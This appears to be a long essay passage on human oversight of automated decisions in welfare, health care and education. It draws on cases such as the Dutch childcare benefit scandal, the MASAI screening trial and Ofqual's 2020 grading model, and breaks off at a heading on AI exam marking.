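The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and settles the amount later. Between 2013 and 2019, it used a risk model trained on earlier cases to score applications, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials weren't told why the model had given a family a high score.

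If a parent under review had not paid a small part of their share of the childcare costs, or couldn't prove they had, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Over several years, these claims could add up to tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

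The model was only one way that parents came to lose their benefits. Officials also investigated childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, which required no algorithm.

Reviewers who don't know why a file was selected can't judge whether it should have been, but better information wouldn't have been enough, because selecting a family for scrutiny is already a decision about them. Suppose 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and one in ten in each group has a gap in their paperwork. The model sends 100 of the Dutch parents and 400 of the foreign parents for review, choosing no better than chance within each group. Officials who make no mistakes will find 10 gaps among the Dutch parents and 40 among the foreign parents. Foreign parents are then four times as likely to lose a year's benefit for the same fault, although no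 official has treated two files differently. If the office retrains the model on the number of gaps found, the model may even rate foreign parents as riskier. The office can detect this only by also reviewing a random sample of applications.

The all-or-nothing rule caused separate harm. Officials who read these files considered parents individually but could not treat them justly, because the rule made almost everything about a family's circumstances irrelevant. Human reviewers could have helped only if they had the authority to reclaim just €200 for a €200 mistake.

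### How governments word the duty

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles for public bodies, the fourth of which is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". It tells departments to make sure humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Where people expect an instant answer, as with a chatbot, departments should exercise control at other stages, by testing the product fully before launch and checking it regularly afterwards. Users must be able to report a problem and prompt a human review. A shorter version on the government's website in July 2026 keeps the rule on high-risk decisions and asks for control throughout the product's life.

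The wording "at the right stages" is sensible, since the stage that mattered most in the Australian case was the choice of the rule. But "validate" is a weak requirement. The benefit official validated the suspension by clicking, and the principle doesn't specify what he should have read first or how much time he should have had. The playbook also states that AI systems lack reasoning and contextual awareness. That assumption is much less safe now than it was in February 2025, and a department that kept humans involved only for that reason might soon feel free to remove them.

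Canada is more specific. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system's likely impact and publish the result before using it. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels. The version adopted in 2023 set these requirements:

| Impact level | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement |
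|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The same |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points, and a human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | The same |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior staff, and better testing and monitoring among the main changes, and mentions no change to the rule on final decisions. Departments must still adopt the safeguards that match their system's level, but adopting them doesn't lower the level, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

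Canada's directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A claimant therefore keeps the directive's protection even if the officer simply clicks to approve the system's output. Under Article 22, that click might remove the protection, which is the worst feature of the European approach.

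The score is the weak point, because a ministry could plausibly describe a suspended benefit as "probably reversible and short-term" on the grounds that it can pay the arrears later. That would put the fraud tool at level II, where no human needs to decide. The description might be true for most claimants, but a woman who loses her tenancy while she waits can't get it back. The department also answers the questions about its own project, so it has a motive to choose the milder answer. Publishing the results makes doing so riskier, provided that someone outside the department reads them.

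### Software that may approve but never refuse

The 2023 directive treated refusals differently in one respect, requiring departments to explain to the person any decision at the higher impact levels that denied a benefit or service. Some offices also let software approve applications by itself but allow only a person to refuse them. Canada's immigration department does this for some visitor visas. Its software can find routine applicants eligible, officers examine the rest, and the department says the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

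The justification is strong because an approval uses no power against the applicant, and a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. The rule also lets officials spend their time on the people with the most to lose.

It does have costs, and one is delay. In the earlier example, software accepted 775 of 1,000 applications and refused 225, with 25 errors in each group. Suppose that many people now apply every week, and the software pays the 775 the same day but passes the other 225 to officials. The backlog stays under control only if

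$$N \cdot r \leq K$$

where *N* is the number of weekly applications, *r* the share that the software passes to officials, and *K* the number of files they can read in a week. If officials can read 200, the backlog grows by 25 a week. After a year, 1,300 people are waiting, and a new applicant in this group will wait six and a half weeks. Managers will then want officials to read faster, which would turn the human refusal into a click.

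The software has already paid 750 of the 775 people who qualify, so only 25 of them wait. Without it, all 775 would have waited. But those 25 are probably people with irregular wages, foreign documents or several employers, and six weeks without money is a temporary refusal that no official had to sign. If the software holds back foreign applicants' claims more often than others, the Dutch problem returns in the form of longer waits. The office should therefore publish waiting times for different groups and pay an advance to anyone who waits beyond a fixed limit.

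Wrongful approvals are the other cost. If each of the 25 people wrongly approved receives £100 a week for ten weeks before the office finds out, one week's applications cost it £25,000. Officials could read all 775 approvals at £15 a file, or £11,625. If they caught 15 of the errors, they would save £15,000, leaving the office £3,375 better off. But like the less careful reviewer in that example, they might also refuse 30 eligible people. On these invented figures, the approve-only rule is clearly better. The balance changes if fraudsters learn what the software accepts, and the office would need random checks to notice, because people who are wrongly approved don't complain.

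Wrongful approvals can also hurt the people who receive the money. In both scandals, the state was reclaiming payments it had already made. An office that approves claims generously and then sends automated demands for repayment has only postponed the refusal until after people have spent the money. The rule should therefore also cover debts, reductions and partial awards, since a partial award refuses the rest of the claim.

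The rule works least well where there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar principle to humanitarian aid, under which software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. But if the money runs out after the 200th household, whoever ranked the households has in effect refused the 201st without a formal decision. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and, in a rural evaluation, missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. A full household survey would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the records for one.

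In social housing, too, every flat that software gives to one family is denied to another, so no decision is purely an approval. In such cases people need to control and publish the rule that ranks applicants, and having an official merely sign the refusals adds little.

### What people using a kiosk wanted

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, tested how people react to decisions made by AI alone, by AI under human supervision, or by a human with AI advice. Each of the 43 participants experienced one of these arrangements while using a self-service kiosk for two tasks, renewing an identity card and dealing with a social-housing request. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which researchers simulate some or all of what participants take to be a working system.

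Neither the arrangement nor the stakes had a statistically significant effect on how fair participants found the process or how willing they were to use it. In interviews, though, participants said they valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They also wanted a conversation before the decision, so they could explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal.

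Aljuneidi and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that standard measures are limited, but the small sample is at least as likely an explanation. If the three groups were about equal, each had 14 or 15 people, and a comparison between groups that small will usually miss any difference below about one standard deviation. So the study gives no good reason to think people don't care who decides. Everyone did both tasks, which made the comparison between tasks more sensitive, so it is a little more surprising that the stakes had no measurable effect.

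The interviews are more useful. A conversation before the decision would have helped the part-time worker, the Australians whose earnings were averaged and the Dutch parents with missing receipts. An official who silently approves a flag doesn't provide one. The participants' wish for real involvement is consistent with larger studies. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises three British studies in which people preferred AI to advise politicians, citizens or experts rather than decide by itself, and wanted it to have considerably less weight than any of these groups.

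### The case for automating more

People who depend on a public service can't escape a bad official any more easily than a bad computer system. In a 2009 study by Sanford Schram and colleagues, welfare case managers in Florida read invented cases and said whether they would cut the client's payments as a punishment. When the file mentioned an earlier sanction, they were more likely to punish a client with a typically black name than one with a typically white name. Lipsky's officials would be tempted to use the name and the old sanction to sort people quickly when they had no time to understand them. A system that isn't given the name can't use it, although it may still pick up race from an address or from past decisions.

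The public may also become less forgiving of such officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports research in which people prompted to think about AI decisions then judged human decision-makers more harshly. A ministry that keeps officials in charge will increasingly have to defend how they make decisions, as well as the principle that humans should make them.

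Software also applies the same rule in every town. This matters more for the state than for a shop because citizens have a claim to equal treatment under the law. Cambridgeshire residents wanted this consistency as well as staff who could make exceptions. But consistency is only worth having if the rule is lawful, and the averaging method that Robodebt applied consistently was unlawful.

Delay may be the strongest reason to automate. Someone who waits two months for an official to find her eligible goes without the money for those two months, and many eligible people never apply because the forms are too difficult. Software can look for these people. Since 2019, Estonia has used its population register to offer family benefits to parents after a birth, without waiting for an application. The parents check the details and accept, and the state pays them. Nobody is accused of anything and the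 rules require little judgment, so having an official read each file first would only delay payments to families with a new baby.

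## Health care

Doctors often need facts that no register holds, whereas a state can pay new parents automatically using only a few facts from a register. The right treatment can also depend on what the patient wants from life. The arguments from dignity and authority give little support for having a person diagnose a stroke, since a diagnosis neither accuses nor coerces anyone. People who want clinicians to keep control therefore rely mainly on reasons specific to medicine.

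### The clinician's duty and the patient's choice

The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino thought that medicine rests on an "act of profession", a public promise to use medical knowledge for the good of the sick. Illness makes people depend on someone who knows more than they do, so they need that person to have made this promise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can't make it because it can't understand moral norms, act consciously or take responsibility.

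But a hospital can also make the promise, and it should then use whatever works best. If a tool detects strokes more reliably than the hospital's doctors, the promise seems to be a reason to use the tool. Omeljančiuk and colleagues partly accept this. They think a clinician who refuses an error-reducing tool without good reason fails in her professional duty. But they deny that accuracy settles what should be done for a particular patient. Pellegrino held that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software increasingly helps with the first two.

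Early prostate cancer shows why the last question is different. In a large British trial, about 3 in 100 men died of the disease within 15 years, whether doctors had operated, given radiotherapy or monitored the cancer. Surgery left more men incontinent or impotent, but the cancer spread in more of those who were monitored. A man couldn't choose a treatment from even a perfect forecast of these outcomes alone, because the choice also depends on how much he would mind each one. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that software that ranks treatments by expected survival in effect makes this choice for the patient.

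This argument supports the patient's control more than the doctor's. A doctor who assumes that everyone wants to live as long as possible makes the same mistake as the software, and a well-designed program could set out the options and ask the patient which he prefers. The doctor's role is more important when a patient doesn't yet know what he wants. A man who learned an hour ago that he has cancer may need help to work out his preferences before a questionnaire can record them.

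Other facts enter the record only if somebody asks about them. Many American doctors see an opioid risk score calculated from a patient's pharmacy records. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on a woman with severe pain from endometriosis. Her hospital stopped giving her opioids and her gynaecologist refused to keep treating her. Her score was apparently high because the records included drugs that a vet had prescribed for her dogs. Like the benefit claimant with two wages in March, she had a simple, innocent explanation.

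Her doctors were at the bedside and could have asked her, but their presence wasn't enough. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, explain this kind of failure with the tracking condition. A system can respond to a patient's reasons only if those reasons reach it. When doctors discount what a patient knows because software suggests otherwise, they wrong her as a source of knowledge, which philosophers call epistemic injustice, and they lose information that her treatment depends on. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that patients as well as clinicians need control, and that clinicians can suffer the same injustice when an AI system leaves no room for what they know.

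The law gives the clinician's duty some force, because a licensing board can stop a careless doctor from practising and an injured patient can sue her. A regulator can stop the use of every copy of a program at once by withdrawing its approval, which no board can do to a whole profession. Manufacturers can also accept liability. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a clinician interpreting them, and its maker took responsibility for its performance. If a doctor has to sign off on the result instead, she may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an output that she can't check.

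Omeljančiuk and colleagues would protect clinicians by prohibiting forced automation and preserving their authority to overrule AI systems. *When Doctors and AI Interact* goes further, arguing for a ban on opaque systems that allow neither meaningful human control nor an explanation. Such a ban could lead to more deaths if an opaque system were clearly the most accurate, as it was in the kidney-matching scenario where British jurors preferred it.

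### Who controls a medical system

*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications on health, all from 2016 to 2021, that used the phrase "meaningful human control". It found no settled meaning for the phrase. Twenty-eight of the publications gave it only one or two paragraphs, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. Of the 168 passages analysed, 124 didn't give a purpose for control. Where writers said who should have control, they usually named clinicians, and they named patients only five times.

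Hille and colleagues think this is too narrow, because nurses, relatives, insurers and designers also affect what happens to a patient, and because patients differ in how much control they want. They distinguish between enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it. With the opioid score, the designers could enable control by showing doctors which prescriptions had raised a patient's score. The doctor and the patient would exercise control by going through those prescriptions together. Someone else would evaluate it, for example by checking how often doctors departed from the score and whether they were right to do so. The publications in the review contained very little about evaluation, though without it nobody would know whether the other two were working.

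Control can also conflict with the patient's good. The review cites work on surgical robots suggesting that in some emergencies a surgeon may have to let the robot act unsupervised, because waiting for her would harm the patient. And a hospital can have control of a system it shouldn't be using at all. Hille and colleagues worry that hospitals will treat the phrase "meaningful human control" as proof of good ethics. Their blog post *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023) calls this "MHC-washing", after greenwashing.

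*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, describes human oversight in health care as more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. One reason is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning a system's output properly. Another is that a single reviewer can't see harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. More time per patient would help with the first problem, but the second requires evaluators, rather than individual doctors, to compare results across thousands of patients.

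### What Irish and Australian jurors asked for

Two citizens' juries have considered AI in health care since the British ones. IPPOSI, an Irish organisation that brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, ran one from September to December 2024 on whether Ireland should increase its use of AI in health care. Saintraint (2025) describes the design in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*. An independent process randomly selected 24 people from 371 detailed applications so that the group reflected the census. They heard experts in six online sessions and then drafted recommendations over a weekend in Dublin. They voted on a five-point scale from "love it" to "loathe it", and passed the 25 recommendations that at least 80% of them could live with.

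The jurors believed above all that AI should "always work alongside humans, never replacing them", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They supported the early use of low-risk tools, monitored by people, to relieve pressure on the health service and help patients take a more active part in their care. They also wanted a regulator with the power to impose penalties and a separate commissioner to handle complaints, a role that IrishHealthPro's *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (2025) describes as a watchdog for patients' rights. They wanted patients to have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose care without it, McCurry (2025) reports in *Citizens' jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI*.

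An Australian citizens' jury met in March and April 2023 to consider when, if ever, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* that the organisers invited 6,000 randomly selected households, received 109 eligible replies and chose 30 people. The jurors spent 15 days online and three together in Sydney. They learned from the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* that some systems can find disease without any help from health workers, so they knew that full automation was possible.

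None of their 15 recommendations requires a clinician to approve each diagnosis. They asked instead for the following:

- Any AI system must perform at least as well as current care, and keep doing so.
- Health workers must have training in a system before they use it on patients.
- Professional bodies must give clear directions on using AI, so that someone is accountable for misuse.
- Monitoring and reporting of bad outcomes must be mandatory.
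- Patients must be able to accept AI, refuse it or hear about the alternatives.

The jurors wanted people involved because they feared that patients would lose human contact and empathy, and that clinicians would lose skills or grow complacent about a system's mistakes. They wanted patients to make informed choices in partnership with professionals. But they also thought that every Australian should have a right of access to AI in health care.

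An autonomous eye test could satisfy the Australian jury's conditions, but it would probably violate the Irish jury's principle. This difference may be partly due to the questions the juries considered. The Irish jurors discussed everything from waiting lists to robotic surgery, where "replacing humans" can mean a ward without nurses, while the Australians mostly discussed tests. Neither result precisely measures wider public opinion. Fewer than 2% of the invited Australian households produced an eligible volunteer, and the four experts who briefed that jury also co-wrote the paper about it.

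Both juries wanted patients to be able to refuse AI, and the Irish jurors also asked for contingency plans in case systems fail. Meeting those demands requires clinicians who can still work well without AI. Evidence from screening and colonoscopy is relevant to how long a health service can rely on them to do so.

### Where machines do well

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software rated the risk of each scan, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts come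 from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (338 of 420) | 73.8% (262 of 355) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

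Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are often aggressive, so their number is a good test of whether screening works. According to the press release, AI reduces them by 12%. The trial doesn't establish this, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI isn't more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

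Finding more cancers at screening isn't a pure gain either. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been dangerous tumours that would have appeared later, and some may never have harmed anyone. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two. Still, when radiologists are scarce, it is hard to reject an arrangement that detects more cancers without raising more false alarms and cuts radiologists' reading work by 44%.

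The MASAI trial shows that software can replace the second human reader for most women. Gommers told the press that the trial doesn't support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist read every scan. That is correct, but because no scan was read by software alone, the trial also can't show that the remaining radiologist is necessary.

In a German study of more than 460,000 women, published in 2025, software was used to check radiologists' work. Radiologists could read a scan first, and the software warned them if they had cleared one that it had flagged as suspicious. Radiologists using the software detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 for colleagues working without it, though the radiologists chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed. Using software as the check avoids the worst weakness of human review, because its performance doesn't decline after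 hundreds of normal scans.

The same arrangement has worked in general practice. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 patient visits. A language model checked some clinicians' notes as they worked, and those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study didn't find a significant difference in how many patients got better, and both companies had an interest in the result.

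Doctors do less well in comparisons of doctors, software and the two together. Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In their 2025 trial, 92 doctors had to decide how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of the model alone. Adding a doctor did not clearly improve on the model's score in either trial, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

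In both trials, though, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, then written down what mattered. A 2026 study of 1,298 people in Britain, by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, shows how much that work contributes. Language models given a full written case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same cases identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or misunderstood the answers.

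Software that interviews patients well might also gather the facts that clinicians learn at the bedside. In 2025 Google researchers tested a model built to take medical histories by text chat, and specialists rated it above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. But the patients were actors who knew their symptoms, the doctors weren't used to consulting by text, and nobody could do a physical examination. The argument for human control based on bedside facts is therefore strongest for physical examination and for patients who can't explain what is wrong, such as small children and people with dementia.

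Agreement between a doctor and an AI system can also mislead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research estimating that clinicians wrongly accept a system's confirmation of their first opinion in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Explanations from the system hardly helped. Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the system's answer stops them from simply copying it, but doesn't protect the patient when both make the same mistake.

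### What happened to the colonoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight likely growths on the screen, and this generally helps. A review of 44 randomised trials found that doctors using the software detected at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it.

In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of how doctors perform when such software is switched off. Four Polish centres had introduced it in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and others without it, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months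 before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised and guessed that relying too much on AI was part of the explanation.

The study can't prove that guess. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured between patients in the two periods, but others may remain. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause and treats the finding as an early signal.

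By contrast, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection in colonoscopies done without AI. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and doctors who were already good at detection improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) finds this reassuring, but notes that Okumura's team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou's account, in which all 19 doctors were experienced and there were too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately.

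If the decline is real, it matters for human control in two ways. It is a cost of automation, which a hospital can weigh against the benefit. Suppose the software adds 8 percentage points to detection when it is on, as in the randomised trials, and the habit of using it takes away 6 when it is off, as in Poland. If *a* is the share of colonoscopies done with the software, a hospital detects more overall when

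$$8a > 6(1-a)$$

which holds once the software is on for more than about 43% of patients. On these figures, most hospitals should use it and keep it on. The calculation may flatter the software, because Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials overstated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

The decline would also weaken human control, which relies on the doctor to catch what the software misses. If the software misses 20 of every 100 adenomas and a doctor spots 12 of those herself, a one-fifth drop in her ability to do so would leave her spotting between 9 and 10. The loss would be small on any one day, and the hospital's overall figures may still look excellent, but catching those adenomas is the reason for having her check the screen at all. Reviewing each case improves results only while the reviewer catches enough errors to outweigh the ones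 she adds, and automation would steadily reduce the number she catches.

The usual remedy is regular practice without AI. But the Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies unaided, and their detection fell anyway. Perhaps the practice has to include feedback on what they missed. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and many of them must have learned to read mammograms before AI could help. A health service that adopts their arrangement should test its radiologists' unaided reading from time to time, because the next generation will have learned with AI's marks already on the screen.

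### Refusing care and renewing prescriptions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The decision must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

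These laws resemble the rule that benefit software may approve but never refuse, and the same argument supports both. Insurers also profit from refusing, at least in the short term, so patients have reason to want refusals to go through someone with professional duties of her own.

A licensed doctor may still refuse a claim without reading the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment. A doctor who signs that quickly has no more control over the decision than the benefit official did. Arizona's law addresses this by requiring the reviewer to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Regulators could enforce this requirement fairly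 easily if insurers had to report how long reviewers spend on each refusal.

The reviewer's employer matters too. In January 2026 the federal government began a trial in six states that has private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician with the time and knowledge to decide well may therefore still work for a firm that earns more when she refuses a request.

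Appeals don't fill the gap. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the refusals that private Medicare insurers issued in 2023, and won more than 80% of those appeals. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, so this doesn't mean that most refusals were wrong. But nobody knows how many of the other patients would have won if they had appealed.

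Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The state suspended some of its rules to allow this. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone. The software refers uncertain cases to a doctor, and the company has malpractice insurance for it. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further and let AI qualify as a prescriber where a state and the Food and Drug Administration both permit it.

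California and Utah conflict less than they seem to. An insurer's refusal overrides what a patient and her doctor have decided, whereas a renewal continues it. When a prescription comes up for renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient, discussed the options and chosen the drug, so much of the clinician's distinctive work is done. Many doctors also approve routine renewals without speaking to the patient, and requiring their approval leaves a patient worse off if she runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for it.

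But the approve-only rule is less safe here than in a benefit office, because a wrongful approval can harm the patient. Suppose a woman who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years is now trying to become pregnant. Some of the most common blood-pressure drugs can harm a fetus. Good software will ask about pregnancy, perhaps more reliably than a hurried doctor would, but it may not ask whether she has also started taking her husband's tablets because hers seemed too weak. Reviewing the 250 cases will catch common mistakes, but if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that the 250 will include no dangerous ones. Utah would need to follow patients after their renewals as well as compare the software's decisions with those of doctors.

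It should also find out who can't use the service. Pennell (2026), in *AI- CA Views*, collects complaints that English patients made to the watchdog Healthwatch during 2025. Some said that AI systems had misunderstood or wrongly altered their requests for medication. One patient, who has learning difficulties and speech problems, couldn't make the system understand a request for a prescription. The complaints show who is likely to suffer such failures, though not how common they are. Those patients need a way to reach a person before their medication runs out.

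## Education

A pupil given the wrong grade often can't correct it without help. She may not realise it is wrong, and she could lose a university place before anyone finds out. The EU's AI Act treats many uses of AI in education and public benefits as high-risk.

### What is particular to teaching

Marking classwork is part of teaching as well as a way to assess pupils. In an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Butler published in 1988, pupils who received only written comments did better on later tasks, while those who received marks did not, even when the marks came with comments. A teacher who reads thirty essays also learns what the class has misunderstood and can change the next lesson. If software marks the essays and the teacher sees only the scores, lessons may get worse even if the marks are accurate.

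A teacher also knows things about a pupil that can't be learned from his exam script. His father may have died in February, or he may understand fractions but struggle to read the question. This knowledge matters when a school decides whether to move him to a lower set. But exam boards deliberately keep it from examiners, who mark the work of pupils they have never met. A bereaved pupil may get a few extra marks, but under a published rule. Teachers' knowledge of their pupils is therefore a much better argument for their control in the classroom than for human marking of national exams.

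Grades also affect pupils' later opportunities, and this can hide mistakes. If a wrong grade at 16 keeps a pupil out of a course she would have passed at 18, there will be no course result to show that the grade was wrong.

Pupils are mostly children, so an adult usually has to notice a mistake and object for them. That adult is often a teacher, which is little help when the school made the mistake. Parents with money and confidence are better able to object than other parents.

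### England's grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, wrote in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* that each student was to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. For each subject, it asked schools to grade every pupil and rank them from strongest to weakest.

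*How Ofqual Standardises Grades* explained that teachers had had no chance to agree on a common standard, so some schools would be more generous than others. Ofqual therefore built a statistical model to adjust the grades. After a consultation, it decided to give a school's past results more weight than its teachers' grades where that would better predict exam results. It also decided not to account for whether a school had been improving.

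For A-levels, the exams that most pupils take at 18, the model first estimated what share of a class should get each grade:

$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

Here *C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share predicted for this year's class, using national data and the exams the pupils took at 16, and *p* is the share predicted in the same way for the earlier classes. *r* is the share of this year's class with those exam results on record. The model then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

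Suppose a school enters 25 pupils for history, all with earlier results on record, and none of its pupils has got an A\*, the top grade, in recent years. National data gave each of those earlier pupils a 2% chance of one. This year 24 pupils are similar, but one did so well at 16 that her chance is 50%. The class average is then

$$q = \frac{24 \times 2\% + 50\%}{25} \approx 3.9\%$$

so *P* is 0 + (3.9 − 2), or about 1.9% of 25 pupils, which is slightly less than half a pupil. She would probably get an A, even if her teachers had put her first and predicted an A\*. In a class of this size, the model ignored the grade they had given her. A pupil at the bottom of the list could likewise fail because somebody in an earlier year had failed.

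When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade, and about 2% were higher. Pupils protested, lawyers prepared challenges, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August the government stopped basing grades on the model's results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils instead received their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

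The complaints appealed to different grounds, and human control would have answered only some of them.

| Complaint | Ground | Would human control have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's grade depended on people who had taken the subject in earlier years | Individual justice | Yes, if someone had judged her own work |
| The model overrode teachers who knew their pupils | Professional judgement | Yes, but teachers applied different standards |
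| Pupils couldn't appeal against the ranking themselves | Procedure | Only with a right of appeal and evidence to use in it |
| Politicians blamed the software | Accountability | Only if those who chose the model had to answer for it |
| Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools | Equal treatment | No, this needed a better rule |

People were involved throughout. The Information Commissioner's Office said in a statement that week that Ofqual maintained its model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the decisions. A teacher who ranks a pupil first exercises judgement but does not control whether first place earns an A\* or a B.

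The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The model had kept national results close to those of earlier years, as it was designed to do and as ministers had asked. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed in office.

The teachers' grades also had a serious fault, which was inflation. About 25% of A-level grades in England were A or A\* in 2019. The model would have raised this to about 28%, but the final figure was about 38%. Pupils at schools that graded cautiously lost out to pupils at more generous ones, though few could have known it. This could have happened even if teachers were honest. If a teacher has four pupils who each have a 75% chance of an A, it is reasonable to predict an A for each of them, although on average one will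 miss it.

Neither the model nor the teachers were good enough to set grades alone, but Ofqual could have combined them differently. Before results day, examiners could have reviewed the coursework and mock exams of pupils whose A-level grades the model had lowered by two or more, which happened to roughly 25,000 grades. The history pupil lost just one grade, so this review would have helped her only if Ofqual had also included pupils whose own records were far above their schools'.

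### Whether AI may mark exams

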